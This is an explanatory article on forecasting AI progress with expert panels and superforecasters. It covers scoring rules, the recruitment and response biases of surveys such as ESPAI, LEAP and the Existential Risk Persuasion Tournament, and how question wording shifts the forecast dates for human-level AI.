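# Forecasting AI progress with panels of experts and superforecasters

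## What a panel forecast is and how it is scored

A panel forecast is a set of probabilities, dates or quantities that a chosen group of people give for future events, usually summarized as one figure such as the median. In artificial intelligence, the events range from the score a system will reach on some test next year to the day when machines can do every human job, which may be decades away or may never come. There is no accepted theory of AI progress from which to calculate these forecasts, so since the 2010s researchers have asked AI scientists, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters". Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on world politics.

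### Kinds of exercise

The simplest exercise is the one-off expert survey. Organisers ask a list of specialists the same few questions once and publish the spread of answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of this kind from 2012 and 2013. It was sent to 549 people in four groups, from philosophers of AI to the field's hundred most cited authors, and 170 replied. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The research group AI Impacts has run it in several rounds since 2016 among authors at leading AI conferences. Nobody scores the respondents, and nobody could yet score their answers to the headline questions. A researcher who in 2012 gave human-level machines a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 was not wrong just because they didn't arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and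 Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on many questions whose answers will become known, and the organisers score everyone. The argument for doing this is that ordinary predictions are hard to check. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who seems to have been wrong can also claim that the event nearly happened or is merely late. Requiring a number and a deadline removes most of this leeway.

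A repeated panel asks the same group of people a new set of questions at intervals. The main example in AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Because the members stay largely the same, FRI can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered, which is hard to do with a series of separate surveys. FRI can also score the short-term forecasts as their questions resolve.

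On an open platform, anyone may register, pick questions and revise an answer at any time. Metaculus, the best known in AI circles, ranks its users against one another and against chance. AI systems can enter too. In September 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth. The newspaper cautioned that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead. Self-selection is the persistent weakness of open platforms, since only people who find a question interesting answer it.

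### Questions and their resolution

Organisers can score a forecast only if everyone can agree afterwards on what happened. A well-formed question therefore specifies the event or quantity to forecast, the deadline, the source that will supply the answer, and how to handle awkward cases. Resolution means deciding the answer under those rules.

A forecast can depend more on the rules for resolving a question than on its subject. LEAP asked how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. (These are seven famous mathematics problems, one since solved, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes.) "Substantially assist" meant that a panel of five specialists would agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. "Solve" meant that the Clay Institute had accepted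 the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who is also a co-author of the LEAP research, explains that he cut his figure for 2027 to 2% after finding the two-year rule, because a qualifying solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. For 2030 he gave 40%, about double the panel's median. His 2% therefore mostly reflects the institute's waiting period, and it would be a mistake to quote it as his view of what AI can do in mathematics. Mayland also suspects that panellists who interpret a loosely worded question differently end up forecasting different things. If so, their median combines forecasts of different events and can't be read as a forecast of any one of them.

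### Scores for probabilities

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability given, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Under the Brier score, someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Many published figures use an older form that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so a Brier score is hard to interpret unless its form is stated. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses the older form and gives the same 90% forecast a score of 0.02 or 1.62.

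The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

For the 90% forecast this comes to 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. The table gives the expected score for four forecasts they could report, under both rules and under a naive rule that takes the distance between forecast and outcome.

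| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 100% under the plain distance, but by reporting 70% under the Brier and logarithmic scores. If b is the belief and r the report, the expected Brier score is b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r², which rearranges to b(1 − b) + (r − b)². The first term does not depend on r, and the second is zero only when r = b. The expected logarithmic score is −b ln r − (1 − b) ln(1 − r), and setting its slope to zero gives b/r = (1 − b)/(1 − r), so again r = b.

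The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. On questions about rare catastrophes, people disagree over probabilities this small, so the choice of rule determines whether their scores differ noticeably.

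A proper scoring rule can also stop being proper when a tournament averages a person's score over every day a question stays open, as tournaments often do. A question about whether something will happen by a certain date closes early if it happens, so the average covers fewer days and each day counts for more. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) notes that this gives forecasters a reason to report higher probabilities than they believe.

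### Calibration

A score on a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In September 2011 the organisers of a US tournament asked whether a lethal confrontation would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the doubled Brier scale, worse than the 1.31 average of untrained people working alone.

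Over many questions one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a person gives 20%, about a fifth should happen. Good calibration is not enough by itself. If 30% of a tournament's questions come out "yes", a person who answers 30% to every one of them is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. Statisticians therefore split the average Brier score into parts:

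Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty of the questions

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how far the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. (Its technical name is "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question.) The last term depends only on how often events of this sort occur. The person who always says 30% has zero calibration error, zero discrimination and a score of 0.21.

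Checking calibration takes a lot of questions. Ten independent events, each with a true chance of 20%, will all fail to happen about one time in nine, so ten such failures are only weak evidence that a forecast of 20% for each was too high. The problem is worse for AI questions because many of them depend on the same pace of progress, so the events tend to happen earlier or later than expected together.

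### Scores for dates and amounts

For a date or an amount, organisers usually ask for quantiles, the values that the answer has, for example, a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of falling below. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents could also answer "never", and these figures exclude the 16.5% who did so for the 90% mark, which makes 2075 earlier than the median for the whole group.

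The standard score for a quantile is the pinball loss. If q is the value that the forecaster gave for probability t, and y is the true answer, then

loss = t × (y − q) if the answer lies above q

loss = (1 − t) × (q − y) if it lies below

Suppose a forecaster gives q as the t quantile. The penalty is t for each unit by which the true answer lies above q, and 1 − t for each unit by which it lies below. For a 90% quantile, these penalties are 0.9 and 0.1. Raising q slightly lowers the penalty by t per unit if the answer lies above q and raises it by 1 − t per unit if the answer lies below. These effects balance when the chance of the answer landing below q is t, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the quantile they actually believe.

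LEAP asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027. Suppose the answer turns out to be 5%, and three people all gave a median of 3%. The first gives 1, 3 and 10 as her quantiles and loses 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.9. The second gives a narrower range, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and loses 2.6. The third gives a much wider one, 0, 3 and 40, and loses 5.0. The rule penalizes both false precision and vagueness. Averaging the loss over many quantiles gives, up to a constant factor, the continuous ranked probability score. Because the loss is in the units of the question, scores for percentages, dollars and years must be rescaled before they can be averaged together.

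### Where superforecasters come from

From 1987 to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 political experts, and he published the results in 2005. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. The study is famous for this, but Tetlock and colleagues later pointed out that it had no formal contest or public winners, and that Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. So the study measured how well experts forecast when they had little at stake.

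From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). After the first year the project took its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them into five teams of twelve. It repeated the selection each year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's 60 superforecasters come partly from this group and partly from Good Judgment Inc, a company that certifies top performers from its own open tournaments.

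The 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues shows how large the advantage was in the second year. These are average Brier scores in the doubled form, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

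Superforecasters scored 46% lower than untrained individuals in the first week and 73% lower in the last. People often quote a different figure, 60%, which is the margin by which the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues attribute more of that margin to the statistical method of combining forecasts than to either training or teamwork.

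If the superforecasters' first-year results had been luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but Mellers and colleagues found no such decline. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reports some slippage over the longer run, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next, still far more than chance would produce. Effort is a more plausible explanation than luck. *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, by a tournament forecaster, argues that the top performers mainly checked the news and updated, sometimes in the last days before a question closed. This is partly supported by the fact that superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, but late updating cannot explain a gap that was already there in the first week. The design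 doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the people and how much from the elite teams and the flattering title, because the project gave its best performers the teams and the title at the same time.

All these comparisons are between superforecasters and other volunteers. There is little evidence on whether superforecasters beat specialists. According to technicalities and colleagues, the popular claim that they beat intelligence analysts by 30% is a misconception, because the comparison was between the project's best combining method, which also used forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters, and a prediction market of analysts. When both sides used a market, they did about equally well. The reviewers found only one study, unpublished at the time, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

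Questions in the tournament's first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's finding that superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters at 100. The Hindustan Times puts the regular forecasters' figure at 60 days, citing a 2015 paper on how well each group distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021), a white paper from the company that sells these forecasts, makes a similar claim for up to 300 days. None of this evidence covers forecasts a decade ahead. Kokotajlo judges that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty, and he warns that the tournament provides no direct evidence about long-range questions on AI. He still thinks its methods are worth copying for those questions because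 they look like general habits of good reasoning, which is a plausible view but an extrapolation.

### Chronology

- 1972: Donald Michie polls 67 British and American computer scientists on when machines will reach adult human intelligence.
- 2012–2013: Müller and Bostrom survey four groups of AI researchers and theorists.
- 2016: AI Impacts runs the first ESPAI; later rounds include 2022 and 2023.
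- 2021: The forecasting company Hypermind opens prize contests on future AI test scores.
- 2022: In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and experts forecast and debate threats to humanity.
- 2025: FRI starts LEAP.

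## Who is asked, and who answers

A panel's published median depends on whom the organisers invite and which of those people choose to answer. In most surveys of AI experts, the large majority of those invited do not answer.

### Invitations and replies

Müller and Bostrom emailed four groups and sent two reminders at ten-day intervals. Reply rates varied enormously.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Rate |
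|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |

People who knew the organisers replied at the highest rate. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and the pair had organised one of the 2012 conferences and hosted the other. The general-intelligence group received 20% of the invitations and supplied 42% of the replies, and its members were convinced that the field should return to building general intelligence. Their large share of the replies probably shaped the main result. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the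 other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050.

ESPAI relies much less on personal networks. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, a response rate of about 17%, which implies roughly 4,300 invitations. The 2016 rate was somewhat higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 round together with the October 2023 round, which expanded to six venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers wrote to around 20,000 people for the 2023 round and offered them $50 each. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, answered at least one question. The December 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts mentions an invitation list in the tens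 of thousands. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was no higher than about 8%, roughly half the 2023 rate.

A response rate of 15% is respectable for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

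Participants in the XPT had to do far more. They spent months forecasting, writing and arguing, and could win prize money. Experts had to apply. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these numbers, which must be a mistake, because Grace and colleagues cite the tournament's paper for estimates from 88 superforecasters.

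For LEAP, FRI compiled a separate list for each of four fields, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe:

- The computer scientists were mostly highly cited AI authors and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two top conferences.
- The economists were frequently cited writers on technology and growth, members of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI.
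- The industry list named contributors to leading models and technical staff at heavily funded AI companies.
- The policy list came from the staff pages of think tanks that work on AI.

FRI also asked invitees to recommend others, including two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This produced another 172 names.

| Field | On the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
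|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These add up to 280 people. LEAP's published total is 339, probably because it includes people who joined on a recommendation. FRI then reclassified everyone by current job, which gives 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. FRI invited 67, and 60 took part.

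The 1,400 or so members of the public are not a cross-section of Americans. FRI first invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects, some of which lasted weeks. Few Republicans over 50 and few people whose education had ended with high school replied, so FRI then sought out more of both. Weighting matches the sample to the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party, but it does not correct for the participants' unusual diligence.

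Experts in LEAP receive $2,000 for a full year of about twelve surveys, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90, so experts earn about $230 an hour and superforecasters about $55. There are also prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. FRI removes anyone who averages both less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per explanation. After three waves, it had removed two experts and 35 members of the public.

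### The people who did not reply

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. In surveys about AI, it could push the results in either direction. People who expect human-level machines soon may be more willing to spend half an hour on a questionnaire about them than people who find the idea silly. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, effectively declined to take part, telling Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, and that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". If many sceptics do the same, the remaining forecasts will be too early and will overstate the danger.

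In the 2023 ESPAI, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Those who did respond expected human-level machines sooner than other respondents, so their under-representation makes the published dates slightly too late. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, though they were only around a tenth of the people invited.

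To test for non-response bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited list, wrote to them personally and obtained three more answers. The two from the most-cited list expected human-level machines earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents were sceptics, but they admit that the sample is too small for a confident judgment. People who answer a personal appeal may also differ from those who still don't reply.

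AI Impacts has taken further steps to address response bias, mainly because critics suspect that people worried about AI inflate its risk figures. Its invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2022 it tested different logos and affiliations, including those of institutes known for their concern about AI, and found no systematic difference in response. In 2023 about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Even if the other 5% were the least worried people, and another 5% who were equally unworried skipped the relevant question, the median answer on human extinction or similar disempowerment would still be 5%.

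That calculation is sound for people who started the survey, but it doesn't cover the 85% who never did. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, they make up only 7% or 8% of everyone contacted, and we can only infer the views of people who didn't respond. The best indirect evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they were alarmed, so the figure is probably not the result of worried activists answering the survey.

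Sceptics who refuse on principle are harder to rule out, because they don't show up in any subgroup of respondents. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, so they are a heavily self-selected sample themselves. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that something like 10% of refusals might have to do with opinions, but doubts that the true share is so high.

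LEAP's organisers had gathered basic facts about everyone on their original lists, so they could compare respondents with invitees. The two groups were similar in experience and academic prominence, but about 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, against 14% of invitees. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to use money and effort to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a grave threat. FRI deliberately defined these ties broadly, to include anyone who works on AI safety. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

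Murphy and colleagues correct for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling, though it hardly changes the headline results. Giving each effective altruist a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of about 1.19 lowers the effective altruists' share from 28% to 14%. Correcting the share of laboratory employees next changes that figure a little, so the procedure cycles through all the traits until every share is close to its target. FRI adjusts for age, experience, gender, continent, education, effective altruism and laboratory employment, and gives each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight.

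This is reassuring about the traits FRI recorded, but raking assumes that within each category the people who answered resemble those who didn't. At most 27 laboratory employees answered the first survey, and each is given more than double weight to make up for absent colleagues. If those colleagues are busier because their work is going well, or know things they can't discuss, reweighting the answers won't recover their views.

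### What makes someone an expert

Much of the argument over who counts as an expert comes from confusing two uses of a panel. When the aim is to learn what a profession thinks, any member of the profession counts as an expert, and the sample must be representative. A panel used for prediction doesn't have to represent anybody, but its members should be people who are likely to be right.

AI Impacts leans towards using its surveys to learn what AI researchers believe, rather than to predict AI progress. People had often claimed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about human extinction, and asking thousands of researchers was a good way to check. Their answers are weaker evidence of what will happen. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting AI progress, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect it.

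One argument for including economists is that several LEAP questions concern employment, investment or the share of working hours that AI assists, and the answers depend on how quickly firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do. Laboratory employees are useful because they see systems before anyone else, but their careers and often their money depend on rapid progress. Some LEAP members also skip questions on which they have inside information, so the results can leave out laboratory employees who know the most about a question. Superforecasters are the only group chosen for the accuracy of their past forecasts, but those forecasts were mostly short-term ones about world politics.

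FRI chose LEAP's panel by reputation, looking for the people "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". It then scores them all so that it can later identify the accurate ones. The XPT brought subject experts and superforecasters together, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining their knowledge and forecasting skill to converge on good predictions. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

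The XPT's AI specialists were only part of a group of 59 experts that also covered nuclear weapons and biological threats, so their median rests on few people. Many of the experts also came from circles where concern about AI was already common. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to the paper's finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader argued that spending several months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for a professor, so the professors who sign up may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The reader suggested recruiting academics from unrelated subjects as a comparison group, which would have helped to separate the effect of expertise from that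 of volunteering.

The organisers' answer was a caveat in the paper's first appendix that the experts who signed up could not be called representative of their fields. In the same discussion about question wording, an FRI employee, speaking personally, said that most of the experts had arrived with considered views. That is a fair reason to think wording affected them less than it affects the public, but it doesn't answer the complaint about which views they arrived with. Attending a meetup is a crude measure of belief and not enough reason to dismiss the experts' estimates. It does mean that a gap between the XPT's two groups can't be read as a gap between knowing about AI and knowing how to forecast. LEAP is less exposed to this problem because it has longer lists and an explicit weight for effective altruism.

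### Dropping out

In a long forecasting exercise, the final panel depends on who stays as well as who signs up. In the XPT, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute discussion described the work as tiring. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for teammates' comments, and never got to know the dozen or so mostly anonymous people on the team. Another stayed for the money and out of a sense of commitment and a belief in the project.

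In LEAP, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% between the second and third. The second drop ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy specialists. The figure of 339 includes everyone who completed at least one of the three surveys, so each forecast comes from fewer people. If a 4% monthly loss continued through three years of monthly surveys, with no returns or replacements, only about a fifth of the original respondents would be left.

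Attrition can also create a trend when nobody has changed their mind. If half of 100 panellists give an event a 20% chance and the other half give it 40%, the average is 30%. If 20 of the panellists who said 20% then leave, the average rises to 32.5%. FRI can avoid this problem by comparing only people who answered both times, once it begins repeating questions in LEAP's second year.

ESPAI sends new invitations to authors for each round, so nobody can drop out between rounds, but the mix of respondents can still change. In 2023, for example, the survey expanded from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the new venues are unlikely to account for the much earlier dates in that year's forecasts.

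## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Researchers in the same survey can give dates for human-level AI more than 50 years apart, depending on how the organisers word the question. ESPAI is the best example, because AI Impacts gives different respondents different versions of its main question and publishes the answers to each version.

### Two definitions and two formats

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reprints the two definitions that respondents saw in 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such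 as sitting on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about FAOL, and it asks in two formats. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities: they say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years: they give the probability that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. These are the median answers from 2023, before any processing:

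| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question defines the milestone and whether it asks for years or probabilities. Researchers who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) 70 years away. Those who named probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away.

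### From three answers to one date

The published dates, such as 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 round, don't appear in this table because AI Impacts turns each person's three answers into a curve and then averages the curves. It needs the curves to combine answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities, and to compare rounds, since "within 20 years" means a different calendar year in each round.

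AI Impacts draws each curve from the gamma family. These curves start at zero today, rise, and level off towards 100%. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx, taken from 0 to t/θ

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 1. A computer tries different values of k and θ and keeps the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's.

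Suppose one respondent gives the median answers for HLMI: a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.6 and θ = 15.5 closely matches these answers, giving 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5%. It also implies probabilities that the respondent never stated, such as 24% within 10 years and 70% within 30.

Now add two more invented respondents. An early one gives 2, 7 and 15 years, which are the 15th-percentile answers in the real data, and a late one gives 20, 50 and 100, the 85th-percentile answers. Their fitted curves, and two ways of averaging all three, look like this:

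| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early respondent | 70% | 96% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Middle respondent | 24% | 50% | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Late respondent | 2% | 9% | 22% | 36% | 50% |
| Mean of the three | 32% | 52% | 64% | 73% | 80% |
| Median of the three | 24% | 50% | 70% | 82% | 90% |

AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year and reports the year in which this mean reaches 50%, which here is about 19 years away. So the "median year" in news reports about ESPAI comes from an averaged curve rather than the middle answer in a list of dates, and it may be a year that no respondent gave.

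Averaging the dates directly would give useless results because some respondents entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and for FAOL it was about 784,000 years.

### The dates in each round

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions have stayed the same since 2016. This is unusual, and it makes rewording an unlikely explanation for changes between rounds. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of that team's data as not directly comparable.

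The first ESPAI, in 2016, put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2061. The three later rounds gave these dates:

| Round | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The HLMI dates and the latest FAOL date come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth round. The earlier FAOL dates come from Grace and colleagues, who say the HLMI date moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, so their figure for 2022 is evidently 2060. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the raw FAOL answers for 2016. Among respondents who named years, the median answer put a 50% chance of FAOL 100 years away, compared with 70 years in 2023.

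Since 2022, FAOL dates have moved 66 years earlier and HLMI dates 17 years earlier, but the time remaining has shrunk by a similar proportion on both questions. Between 2022 and 2023 it fell by about 35% on each. FAOL was 3.8 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. Whatever makes people give later dates for occupations seems to have stayed much the same from round to round, so either question would do for following the trend, though the choice matters a great deal to anyone who wants an actual date.

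AI Impacts released the newest figures in September 2026, in a report introduced by its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but respondents had answered in December 2024, so the 2042 date reflects opinion from 21 months before publication. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its invitations. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

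### Why occupations come decades after tasks

Grace and colleagues' results place FAOL 69 years after HLMI, even though FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation better. Grace and colleagues make nearly the same point when they write that reaching HLMI would imply that FAOL had already arrived or was close.

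Different people answered the two questions, so no individual has to be contradicting themselves. But both groups came from the same list of authors, and there is no reason to think that one was so much more sceptical than the other. This makes it hard to say when AI researchers as a group expect machines to be able to do all human work. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

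Unlike the FAOL question, the HLMI question also includes the assumption that scientific activity will continue without major disruption. Someone who fears a war or economic collapse should therefore give later dates for FAOL. But this can't account for much of the gap. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50. For disruption alone to lower the estimate from 50% to 10%, a respondent would need to think that a disruption big enough to prevent full automation was about 80% likely.

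The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before respondents reach FAOL, they answer questions about particular occupations, including truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They have therefore already thought about some occupations that are difficult to automate, and FAOL requires automating even the hardest one. HLMI likewise requires machines to do even the hardest task, but "every task" is abstract, and people who read it probably picture typical tasks rather than the hardest ones. The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of employers, licences and customers who prefer a person, even though the instructions say to ignore adoption.

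These explanations are guesses, and AI Impacts doesn't claim to know the answer either. Portfolio reports that the paper on the 2024 round describes the size of the gap as unclear and suggests that the definitions and phrasing may account for part of it. AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by leaving out the questions about particular occupations for a random part of its sample.

Most readers never learn that the two wordings produced different dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 results and found that six gave only the HLMI date (2047), one gave both dates, none gave only the FAOL date (2116), and 13 gave neither. The usual summary of the survey is "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047," but the results support 2116 equally well.

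### Naming a year or naming a probability

The format of a question changes the answer less than the definition does, but the format effect is harder to excuse because both formats describe exactly the same event. For HLMI in 2023, the two formats gave dates about 20 years apart for a 50% chance. People who named years put a 10% chance five years away, while people who named probabilities put it ten years away. In both cases, the wait was twice as long under one format as under the other.

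Forecasts for single occupations are also earlier when respondents are asked for a year instead of a probability. Respondents asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year. The first group's median for 2073 was 90%, while the great majority of the second group expected the chance to reach 90% before then.

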